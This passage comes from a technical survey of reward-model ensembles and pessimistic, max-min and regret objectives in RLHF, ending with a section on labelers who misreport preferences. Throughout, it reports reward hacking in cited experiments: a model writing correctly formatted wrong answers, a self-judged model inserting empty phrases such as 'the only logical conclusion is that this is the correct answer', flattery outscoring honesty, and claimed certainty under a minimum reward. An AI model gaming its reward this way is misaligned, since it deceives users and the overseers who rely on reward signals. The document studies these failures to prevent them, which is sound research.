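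Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten reward models, eight of which score an answer high and two of which score it low. Suppose the eight give it 2 points and the two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the minimum is 0. With β = 0.2, the exact formula gives 0.32, but the Gaussian version gives −0.18, which is lower than any reward model's score. The scores alone don't show whether the two low-scoring models correctly marked down a false answer or misjudged a true one.

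Such a penalty helps only if disagreement among the reward models reflects real uncertainty. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error in the estimated variance at about 71% with five reward models. They also note that preference data usually record only which answer a person chose, so a choice made with 51% confidence looks the same as one made with 99%. They suggest training reward models on stated confidence with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score.

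### What the early experiments found

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), an early attempt at using ensembles this way, tested whether disagreement among fine-tuned reward models gave accurate estimates of their uncertainty, and found that it did not. The paper suggests this was because the reward models all came from the same pretrained language model and were too similar.

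A year later, Coste and colleagues got much better results. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgment, and trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on its choices for 46,000 prompts. In one version they reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds.

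They then selected the best of up to 12,500 answers. Under the minimum and the disagreement penalty, the large model's rating of the selected answer never declined as the number of answers grew. The final ratings were about 30% better than those from a typical single reward model, or about 75% better with the reversed choices. The mean did as well with clean data, but its ratings started to decline with the reversed choices.

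With reinforcement learning, the two cautious methods reduced reward hacking, and they eliminated it when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drift, with a weight of 0.01. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a weight of 0.2, and that larger penalty made the answers noticeably worse.

Their measurements also suggest why training on the mean worked less well with noisy data. During that training, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about two and a half times, compared with about 20% under the disagreement penalty. The language model increasingly gave answers that some reward models overrated. In that experiment, disagreement was more often a sign of reward hacking than of a good but unusual answer.

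Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about taking the minimum score. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, and built ensembles of five. To put the reward models on a common scale, they added a training term that pulled the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

The table shows how often the chosen answer beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. The reward models in each ensemble were pretrained separately, which worked better than using reward models that shared their pretraining.

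| Task and reward-model size | Single reward model | Lowest score | Mean minus standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 88.3% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| Helpful dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| Helpful dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 79.2% | 79.7% | 81.6% |

Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum worse overall than the alternatives, although the differences were small and it did slightly better than the mean when the smallest reward models scored summaries. It beat a single reward model in every row of the table. The minimum gained more by screening out bad answers than it lost by marking down good ones on which the reward models disagreed. But the reward model used to evaluate the results was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may have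 shared some of the ensemble's mistakes.

### Errors that every reward model makes

Eisenstein and colleagues found several mistakes shared by all the reward models in an ensemble. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the helpful-dialogue answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original. Training against each reward model alone produced the same habits. These ensembles averaged the reward models' scores, but taking the lowest score doesn't protect against shared mistakes either.

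Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much averaging helps. If J evaluators have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

If five evaluators each have variance σ² and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of their average is 0.6σ², and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 0.5σ². In one test on real evaluators, four were equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

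The minimum is affected differently. Write each reward model's error as a shared part c plus an individual part uᵢ. For an answer of quality q, the lowest score is

q + c + minᵢ uᵢ

Taking the minimum leaves the shared error unchanged, so only the models' individual errors create the penalty for disagreement. If three-quarters of the variance in the earlier example were shared, the minimum would subtract half as much, and the honest answer would average 0.42 and the false one 0.38. Developers can catch more of any one model's mistakes by using reward models with more varied errors, but taking the minimum then lowers the scores of honest answers more when the models disagree about them.

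Developers can't measure the error that the reward models share by comparing the models with one another. If all five give 0.9 to a confident answer and 0.6 to a hedged one, the confident answer may be better, or all five may overrate confidence. In their proof, Afrin and Shihab add any amount to an answer's quality and subtract the same amount from every evaluator's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Any method that uses only the scores, including taking the minimum, therefore treats the two cases alike. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a verified answer.

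Afrin and Shihab also compared the minimum with the mean directly. A small language model drafted 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and five evaluators scored them. Selecting the answer with the highest minimum score gave a correct answer 10.8% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the highest mean score and 7.5% for the best single evaluator. The difference between the minimum and the mean is one problem out of 120. The test was hard for any method, since only 3% of the drafts were correct.

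*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an ensemble averages the scores of n independently trained reward models, the ideal trained language model approaches the one that their long-run average score would produce as n grows, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If that long-run average equals true quality, the ensemble ends up as good as perfect evaluation, but if it contains a shared bias, the language model learns the bias.

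The theorem doesn't cover the minimum score, which has a worse limit. As independent reward models are added, the lowest score for each answer approaches the lowest that any training run could produce. Even if the reward models are right on average, the language model ends up training on that lowest score, which penalizes answers the reward models disagree about, however good those answers are.

Shared errors can also emerge late in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) asked language models whether an answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. A model that judged its own GSM8K answers improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%. When training continued, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

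Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators gave a smoother reward but ended in the same collapse. An average of logarithms already gives fairly heavy weight to a single low rating. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and the fourth puts it at 1%, the average is −1.16, which is worse than the −0.69 for an answer that all four rate at 50%. Rentschler and Roberts report that most of the evaluators ended up rating the empty phrases highly. Using the minimum might have delayed the collapse if one evaluator had kept rating those phrases low, but they didn't test it.

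Showing the evaluator the correct answers to 1% of the training problems largely prevented the collapse. With 10%, accuracy stayed stable.

### Taking the minimum without a reward model

Direct preference optimization trains a language model on preference data without a reward model, raising the probability of the answers people chose relative to those they rejected. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) split the preference data into parts, use this method to train a separate version of the language model on each part, and give every answer a probability proportional to the lowest that any version gives it.

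Suppose one version gives an honest answer a probability of 60% and the other gives it 20%, while both give a false answer 35%. Leaving aside a correction that makes the versions comparable, the honest answer has the higher average, 40% to 35%, but the false one has the higher minimum, 35% to 20%. In practice, the system drafts an answer from one version, then keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability either version gives it divided by the drafting version's probability. If the first version does the drafting, the system keeps the honest answer a third of the time and the false one every time.

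Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for the simplified case of a finite list of prompts and answers. It bounds how far the trained system can fall short of any other way of answering, and the bound depends on how often the alternative's answers appear in the data. For a single prompt and an alternative that always gives the same answer, the bound grows with the square root of 1/d, where d is that answer's share of the data. If an honest answer makes up one in a thousand of the answers, the bound is about 22 times looser than if it makes up half. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the rare honest answers whose scores the minimum is most likely to lower.

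The method worked well in tests of general answer quality. Ordinary direct preference optimization improved at first and then got worse as training continued, while the ensemble versions levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the ensemble's answers beat the original model's 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the better of two rival methods designed for the same problem. Two or three ensemble members were enough, and on some models adding more made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from.

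Disagreement between the versions could make the system abstain instead of pushing it towards the familiar answer. If the versions have no plausible answer in common, the system keeps rejecting its own drafts. Barla and colleagues suggest that it could then answer "I do not know", but they leave this for future work.

### Combining rewards for different qualities

Developers also combine evaluators that measure different things, and the way they combine them can cause reward hacking even when each evaluator is sound. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on maths with equal rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. Over five training steps, the model learned to write short, correctly formatted wrong answers. Its total reward rose from 1.445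 to 1.973 out of 3, while its reward for correctness fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

Taking the lowest of the three rewards would have removed the reward for that shortcut, since a wrong answer would get 0 however well formatted it was. But a correct answer in the wrong format would also get 0. Until the model learned the format, getting the answer right would not increase its reward.

Yuan and colleagues instead adjusted the reward weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that was low, unstable or no longer improving. Across three sets of maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 55.9% accuracy before training, 37.5% after training with equal weights and 60.7% after training with adjusted weights. Format compliance was 94% with equal weights and 70% with adjusted weights.

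### Truthfulness and stated confidence

No known study measures truthfulness or stated confidence when the lowest score in an ensemble sets the reward. In the closest experiment, by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models scored summaries on whether their source documents supported them, but the ensemble used the mean score. Training made the summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers, and all five reward models rewarded these changes. Leaving out numbers avoids getting them wrong, so these summaries may be more truthful but less useful.

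Some studies measure truthfulness without using an ensemble of reward models. *TruthRL* (2025) gives different rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance, and reduced the share of wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% in one comparison. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) tested a penalty for disagreement among five reward models, but reported the calibration of the reward models rather than that of the language model they trained.

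For stated confidence, the theory of scoring rules gives a clear prediction. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to give an answer and a confidence c, using these two rewards among others:

- correctness: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one
- confidence: 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

Neither reward alone gives the model a reason to misstate its confidence. The first ignores c, and the second is the quadratic score plus one point. The paper adds them together with fixed weights, which preserves the incentive for honesty. Suppose a developer took the lower of the two instead. A wrong answer would earn 0 whatever the stated confidence, because the correctness reward would always be the lower one. A right answer would earn 1 − (1 − c)². If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward would be

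p[1 − (1 − c)²]

which is highest at c = 1. A model with a 10% chance of being right would do best to claim certainty, because the minimum removes the penalty for being confidently wrong.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also relies on a sum. It rewards a correct answer and subtracts the squared error in the stated confidence, which gives an expected reward of

p² − (c − p)²

The best strategy is therefore to state confidence p and give the answer most likely to be right, and these two incentives don't interfere with each other.

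These rewards require someone to know the correct answer. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that disagreement within an ensemble could be used when nobody knows it, but doesn't test the idea. Its proposed penalty is the distance between the model's confidence and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong, rather than the square of that distance. As with the forecaster who exaggerated from 70% to 100%, this encourages a model to claim certainty whenever it thinks it is more likely right than wrong. Relying on ensemble disagreement would add a second problem, because evaluators that share an error agree, and the model would learn to be confident in their mistake.

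## One reward model chosen by an adversary for the whole policy

A milder alternative to taking the lowest score for each answer is to make the adversary pick one reward model and apply it to everything the language model writes. Call the probabilities that the language model gives to each answer on each prompt its policy, π. The developer looks for

the policy π that maximizes min over R in 𝓡 of E[R(x, y)]

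where 𝓡 is a set of reward models consistent with the preference data, and E averages over prompts x and the policy's answers y.

Whether the adversary chooses a reward model for each answer or one for the whole policy can matter a lot for honesty. Suppose ten reward models each wrongly give the honest answer 0 instead of 1 on a different tenth of the prompts, while all ten give a flattering answer 0.4. The honest answer's lowest score is then 0 on every prompt, so an adversary who chooses a model for each answer always makes flattery score higher. But an adversary who must choose one model for the whole policy can't do this, because every model gives the honest policy an average of 0.9 and the flattering policy 0.4.

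This protection depends on the set of reward models the adversary can choose from. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) uses a set that limits the reward model's error on each prompt separately. The adversary can then pick the worst scores prompt by prompt, much as the rectangular adversary in robust reinforcement learning combines the worst transitions from different models.

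### Building the set from preference data

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023), an early analysis, assumes that an answer's true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The developer first finds the weights θ̂ that best fit people's choices. The set contains all weights close enough to θ̂, where weights may differ from θ̂ only slightly in combinations of features that people have often compared, but by more in the rest. The developer makes the set large enough to contain the true weights with high probability.

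For a set of this shape, the worst-case average has a formula. If φ̄ is the average of the features in the policy's answers and v is the features of a reference answer, it is

(φ̄ − v)·θ̂ − f‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖

leaving out a small stabilizing term. The first part is the estimated reward, measured relative to the reference. The second is a penalty for uncertainty, in which f is the size of the set and Σ summarizes the feature differences in the data. The penalty is large when the policy differs from the reference in ways that people have rarely compared.

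The penalty uses a reference because preference data reveal only differences between rewards. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two answers with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives information only about the second weight, since the first adds the same amount to both rewards. Without a reference, the first weight can make the penalty grow without limit, even though it doesn't affect which answer is better. Subtracting the second answer's features removes that weight from the calculation. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference.

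A developer might want the penalty because, with enough comparisons, it can produce a better policy. In one case with four possible answers, a policy chosen to maximize the best-fitting reward model's reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The worst-case policy's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

### Turning the adversary into a training loss

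Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version that is easy to run. They replaced the boundary of the set with a price, so the adversary can pick any reward model but pays for a poor fit to the preference data. The developer looks for

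the policy π that maximizes min over R of {η(E_π[R] − E₀[R] − β × drift) + L(R)}

where E₀ is the average under a reference policy, drift measures how far π has moved from the starting model, L(R) is how badly R fits the data, and η sets how much rewards count compared with fit. The problem then simplifies in three steps:

1. Under some conditions on the reward models, the order of the choices doesn't matter, so the reward model can come first and the policy second.
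2. For a fixed reward model, the best policy follows the e^(R/β) formula described earlier.
3. That formula can be inverted, so every policy corresponds to a reward model, up to a constant for each prompt. Subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels the constant.

The developer can therefore forget about reward models and choose the policy that minimizes

preference loss + ηβ × E₀[−log π(y|x)]

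The first term is the direct preference optimization loss. The second is the ordinary supervised loss for imitating answers, applied to answers from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues used the answers people preferred as the reference in their experiments. So under these assumptions, a developer who adds a little imitation of preferred answers to preference training is already optimizing against an adversarial reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) later derived a similar equivalence for a different training penalty.

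A small example from Liu and colleagues shows what the imitation term does. There are three possible answers, a, b and c, and the only data are one comparison in which a person preferred a to b. Direct preference optimization pushes the probability of b to zero but doesn't determine how the rest is divided between a and c, so it may give c a probability of 50%. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to a. This is an improvement in their example because c is the worst answer. But c does not appear in the loss, so the method would also push its probability to zero if it were the only honest answer.

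### When one reward model decides the result

If every reward model in the set gives the honest policy its highest average reward, the proof for the pessimistic forecaster applies again, and honesty maximizes the worst case. For a language model that can answer each prompt independently, this condition requires every reward model to rank the honest answer first on every prompt. If even one reward model ranks another answer higher on one prompt, honesty may no longer maximize the worst case.

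Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The language model can be honest or flattering, and two reward models fit the data equally well. Both score a refusal at 0, which serves as the reference.

| Policy | First reward model | Second reward model | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |

Honesty has the higher average reward, but flattery has the higher minimum. If the language model can randomize, its best policy against the minimum is to be honest about 9% of the time and to flatter otherwise, which earns 0.45 under both reward models. Adding more reward models that score honesty higher doesn't help. With nine copies of the first reward model and one of the second, honesty averages 0.9 and flattery 0.41, but the minimums stay the same.

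Penalizing the adversary for choosing a reward model that fits the preference data poorly reduces this problem. If rewards and fit count equally and we ignore the penalty for drift, constant honesty beats constant flattery when the second reward model's loss on the preference data exceeds the first's by more than 0.4, because the adversary is then penalized too heavily for using the second model. The fit penalty helps only if the preference data contain evidence against the second model.

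The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference is the honest policy instead of a refusal, honesty scores 0 under both reward models and flattery scores −0.6 and 0.5, so honesty has the higher minimum. If the reference is flattery, flattery has the higher minimum. A policy identical to the reference always scores 0, so the developer will depart from it only for a policy that scores at least as high under every reward model. When the reward models disagree about honesty, as they do here, the language model ends up as honest as the reference. If the reference is the preferred answers, the language model is honest only to the extent that people preferred honest answers.

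Wang and colleagues propose judging a policy by its largest regret instead of its lowest reward. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the highest reward any policy could get from the same reward model. The honest policy has a regret of 0 under the first model and 0.5 under the second, while flattery has 0.6 under the first and 0 under the second. The comparison now favours honesty, but only narrowly, and if policies can randomize, the best one is honest only 55% of the time. Regret needs no reference policy, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores raises both rewards equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

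They tested both objectives by training language models and scoring the results with a separate reward model. The regret method peaked at 1.43 and the lowest-reward method at 0.79. PPO and GRPO, two standard training methods that don't protect against errors in the learned reward, reached 1.20 and 1.27, so the lowest-reward method did worse than having no protection. The experiment measured general quality, and the result may depend on how large an error the adversary could introduce.

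### Penalizing answers because they are rare

Even if the best-fitting reward model favours honesty, sparse data can let the adversary choose one that scores the honest answer low. In the simplest case of the formula from Zhu and colleagues, each answer has its own weight and people compare it only with the reference answer. The penalty on an answer is then proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of those comparisons.

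Suppose the penalty is 3/√m for an answer that appears in m comparisons. An honest answer has an estimated reward of 1.0 and appears in 25 comparisons, so its worst-case reward is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A flattering answer has an estimated reward of 0.5 and appears in 2,500, so its worst-case reward is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. A language model that maximizes worst-case reward should therefore flatter, although there is no evidence that honesty is worse. An admission that the answer is unknown, or an unpopular truth that few people have written down, could lose in the same way.

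Zhu and colleagues intend the penalty to mark down rarely seen answers. That makes sense if most of these answers are nonsense that the reward model has overrated, but the formula penalizes rare true answers in the same way. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method, but like the one from Barla and colleagues, it ensures little about honest answers if the comparisons rarely cover them.

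With 100 relevant comparisons instead of 25, the honest answer's penalty falls to 0.3 and its worst-case reward rises to 0.7, well above flattery's. The comparisons needn't involve the same answer if the reward depends on features that many answers share. For example, people's judgments of admissions of ignorance on one topic can reduce the penalty for admissions on another, provided the features represent what the admissions have in common.

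### Pessimism when choosing among drafts

Developers can apply the same penalty without further training by using it to choose among drafts in best-of-N selection. If a policy always gives the same answer to a prompt, its lowest average reward under any reward model in the set is that answer's lower confidence bound, which is the estimated reward minus an allowance for uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects drafts by such a bound and proves that the loss in quality from imperfect selection shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of preference data.

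The penalty that Yu and colleagues used for unusual answers is a practical substitute for this allowance. Their score is

reward − λ × (prediction error)²

where the prediction error comes from the small network described earlier, which they trained on the language model's own answers to GSM8K training problems.

On GSM8K, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% and then fell as the number of drafts rose to 512. With the penalty added, it peaked at 82.6% and then fell by only 1.5 points. The penalty also helped on problems unlike those the small network had seen, but there combining it with the reward model lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, final accuracy was 8.5% with the reward model alone, 10.1% with both and 11.9% with the penalty alone. On the harder reasoning problems mentioned earlier, the two together reached 11.0%, half the accuracy of the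 penalty alone.

The small network had to be imperfect for this to work. Larger versions predicted the features more accurately but selected slightly worse answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks also predicting the features of unusual answers well.

Some of the improvement came from formatting. On one problem, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 drafts a long, wrong answer that ignored the instruction to put the final number after a marker. The penalty moved it down to 996th. On another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the required format from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most drafts contain the right answer but some break the format, and the penalty filters those out.

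Their theory assumes that true quality depends only on the features in which typical answers vary, so anything atypical about an answer can mislead the reward model but can't make the answer better. Under that assumption, ordinary best-of-N loses a fixed share of the achievable quality, however many drafts there are. That share is 29% if the misleading part of the score varies as much as the true part. With a suitable penalty, the share shrinks towards zero as the number of drafts grows. But the assumption fails when an answer is right because of what makes it unusual, and the penalty then removes what selection should reward.

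Another approach is to select less aggressively. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-N to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize. They prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction once. A developer with some true scores to calibrate against can therefore look for the best number of drafts, or choose among the drafts at random with better odds for higher scores.

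This hedging doesn't penalize an honest draft for being unusual. But if only 1% of drafts are honest, the chance that at least one appears is 63% with 100 drafts and 10% with ten, so stopping early can mean that no honest draft is generated. Khalaf and colleagues report that hedging clearly outperforms standard best-of-N, while Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as limited.

### Using an adversary to correct the reward model

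An adversary can also search for bad answers instead of unfavourable reward models. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model to write answers that a target reward model scored above average and a second reward model scored as low as possible. They kept the answers with unusually large disagreement between the two, reasoning that these were probably bad answers that the target had overrated.

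The attack worked on three leading reward models of the time. For a model with 27 billion parameters, human judges agreed in 100% of cases that the adversary's answer was worse than the ordinary answer it had outscored. They agreed in 83% of cases for a model with 70 billion parameters and 79% for one with 340 billion. The first model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

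Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, pairing each with an ordinary answer that was marked as preferred, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the corrected reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against a conventional one. The whole process took about three times as much computing as standard training.

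When reward models disagree about an honest answer, optimizing against the minimum uses the lower score, whether or not it is right. After adversarial training, the language model instead trains on the corrected reward model's score alone, with no deduction for disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues give a reason to prefer this. Their measure of disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), compared with −0.70 among the adversary's answers, so penalizing disagreement on ordinary answers would mostly add noise.

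But the correction can itself penalize honesty. In the business-plan example, the first reward model gives honesty 1 and the second gives it 0, which is the pattern the adversary looks for. The honest answer would be added to the training data as a rejected answer, and the new reward model would learn to score honesty lower. The human judgments suggest that most of the answers the adversary found were bad, but the judges assessed general quality and left up to a fifth of the pairs unconfirmed. Bukharin and colleagues add the examples without human review to save money, so a developer worried about honesty could have people check them first. Review wouldn't catch a flaw that both reward models share, because the adversary looks only for answers on which they disagree.

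## Labelers whose preferences feed a max-min objective

The people whose choices train a reward model are reporters too, and they may care how the language model ends up behaving. A labeler who knows how the developer will combine everyone's preferences can answer dishonestly to pull the model towards their own taste. A max-min objective maximizes the satisfaction of whoever is worst off, which protects minorities but also gives people a reason to seem harder to please than they are.

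### Training for the worst-off group

The usual method fits one reward model to everyone's choices, so the larger a group is, the more it shapes the result. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed giving each group u its own reward model Rᵤ and looking for

the policy π that maximizes minᵤ E[Rᵤ(x, y)] − β × drift

The max-min objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should make its least satisfied member as well off as possible. Developers rarely know the groups of labelers in advance, so the algorithm infers them. It assigns each labeler to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on the choices of the labelers assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Then, at each step of training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language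 model to raise that reward.

The case for a max-min objective is strong when one group is much smaller than another. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of labelers with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 70% of one group's choices. When the other group outnumbered it ten to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing, while accuracy for the larger group was 72%.

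They also compared trained language models with the original on 50 prompts. The max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A model trained on a single reward model won 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when the second group was a small minority. The max-min model therefore did better by the second group's standards without doing worse by the first's. But the simulated labelers had no stake in the result, so the experiment couldn't show whether real labelers would stay honest.

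### Two labelers on a line

Suppose two labelers disagree about how gentle a chatbot's criticism should be, on a scale from 0 (blunt) to 1 (gentle). Ana's ideal is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.6, and each is less satisfied the further the result is from their ideal. The max-min result is the midpoint, 0.4, which is 0.2 away from both ideals. If Ana instead reports an ideal of 0, the result moves to 0.3, which is 0.1 from her true ideal and 0.3 from Ben's.

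If the developer trained the chatbot for Ana alone, she would do best to report 0.2, because she would get 0.2. The same goes for Ben, so the incentive to lie comes only from combining the two. The proof about the pessimistic forecaster doesn't apply here, because the forecaster's report couldn't change the evaluators she faced, while Ana's report changes one of them. Her report makes 0.4 look worse for her than it is, which moves the max-min choice towards the value she wants.

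Ben can exaggerate too. If Ana reports 0, his best reply is 1, and her best reply to that is still 0. The result is then 0.5, which is 0.3 away from what Ana actually prefers. When both exaggerate, the worst-off labeler is worse off than if both had been honest.

Averaging the reported ideals doesn't solve the problem. With two labelers the average is the midpoint, and with more of them Ana can still pull it towards her, only less far. Among a hundred labelers, reporting 0 instead of 0.2 moves the average by 0.002. Under the max-min rule it moves the result by 0.1 however many labelers there are, as long as hers is the lowest ideal. (Averaging proper scoring rules keeps a forecaster honest because she doesn't write the rules, whereas a labeler's report is one of the numbers that go into the average.)

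The median removes the incentive to misreport if the number of labelers is odd. If Cleo joins with an ideal of 0.7, the median is Ben's 0.6. Ana is already below it, so reporting 0 changes nothing, and reporting a number above 0.6 would push the median away from her ideal. Cleo likewise can't raise the median by reporting a higher number, and reporting one below 0.6 would lower it. Ben already has what he wants. If the number of labelers is even, taking the midpoint of the middle two reports restores the incentive, and with only Ana and Ben this is the same as the max-min rule.

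Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules for choosing a point on a line. He assumed that people report only their ideal point and like a result less the further it moves from that ideal in either direction. He showed that every strategyproof rule that treats people alike and never picks a result they would all agree to change is a median of their ideals and some fixed ballots. The designer chooses these ballots in advance, and there must be fewer of them than people.

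### What honesty costs the worst-off labeler

The median ignores how far away a minority is. Take five labelers, one with an ideal of 0.1 and four with an ideal of 0.7:

| Rule | Result if all are honest | Distance from the lone labeler | Distance from the other four | Can exaggeration pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint (max-min) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.12 | Yes |
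| Median | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| Median with four fixed ballots at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | No |

Under the plain median, the worst-off labeler is twice as far from the result as under the max-min rule. Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the max-min distance unless it uses payments or chance.

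The fixed ballots in the last row give the same result that exaggeration would produce under the midpoint rule, where the lone labeler would report 0, at least one of the others would report 1, and the result would be 0.5. The results match for any set of ideals between 0 and 1. If everyone exaggerates as far as it helps them, the midpoint rule ends at 0.5 when there are ideals on both sides of 0.5, and otherwise at the ideal closest to 0.5. A median gives the same results from honest reports if it includes fixed ballots at 0.5, one fewer than the number of labelers. A developer who expects everyone to exaggerate can therefore switch to this median without changing the result, and also learn what people actually want.

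A lottery can reduce the ratio to 1.5, which Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove is the best possible with chance. In the lottery described in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), the designer picks the lowest reported ideal with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4, and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If Ana reports 0 instead of 0.2, the midpoint moves 0.1 closer to her ideal, an average gain of 0.05. But a quarter of the time the designer picks 0, which is 0.2 from her ideal, an average loss of 0.05. The gain and loss cancel, so lying leaves her neither better nor worse off on average.

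### What one dishonest labeler can do

Labelers for language models compare answers that differ in many ways at once, instead of naming a point on a line. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) treat rewards as weighted sums of d features, as Zhu and colleagues did, but give each of k labelers their own private weights. Each labeler compares n pairs of answers, and the more one answer's reward exceeds the other's, the more often they choose it. A dishonest labeler picks false weights and answers as if they were real.

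Max-min training isn't strategyproof, so a labeler can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose answers are scored on directness and politeness, with a polite answer at (0.5, 0.5) and a blunt one at (0.75, 0). Ana cares only about directness, so her weights are (1, 0), while Ben's are (0.5, 0.5). The polite answer gives both of them a reward of 0.5. The blunt one gives Ana 0.75 and Ben 0.375, so the max-min rule picks the polite one. If Ana pretends to dislike politeness and reports (1, −1), the polite answer appears to give her 0, and the rule switches to the blunt one. Her true reward rises to 0.75. If the language model can mix the two answers, lying gets her 0.64, which is still more than the 0.5 she would get by reporting honestly.

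Ben gets 0.375, less than either of them had before, although the rule is meant to protect whoever is worst off. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.56.

Maximizing the total reward instead can let a single labeler do much more damage. In an example adapted from the same paper, ten labelers each get 0.1 from answer a and nothing from answer b, while an eleventh gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. If everyone is honest, the developer picks a, for a total of 1. But suppose b also has a feature that nobody cares about, and the eleventh labeler claims to value it enough to outweigh the other ten together. The developer then picks b, and the total falls to 0.01. The liar gains only 0.01, and the example would still work if that gain were smaller.

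### The price of exact strategyproofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof turns training into an election. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if voters can rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. The theorem doesn't apply to medians on a line, because people there can't rank the options in any order.

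Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer worth 1 to them, share a second choice worth 0.99, and get almost nothing from any other answer. The second choice has a total reward of 9.9, but a dictator's favourite has a total of about 1. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, since every favourite is equally bad for the other nine labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the proof to all strategyproof rules that use chance.

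### Why the pessimistic median is only approximately strategyproof

To do better than this, a method has to rely on some structure in people's preferences or in what the language model can do. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate:

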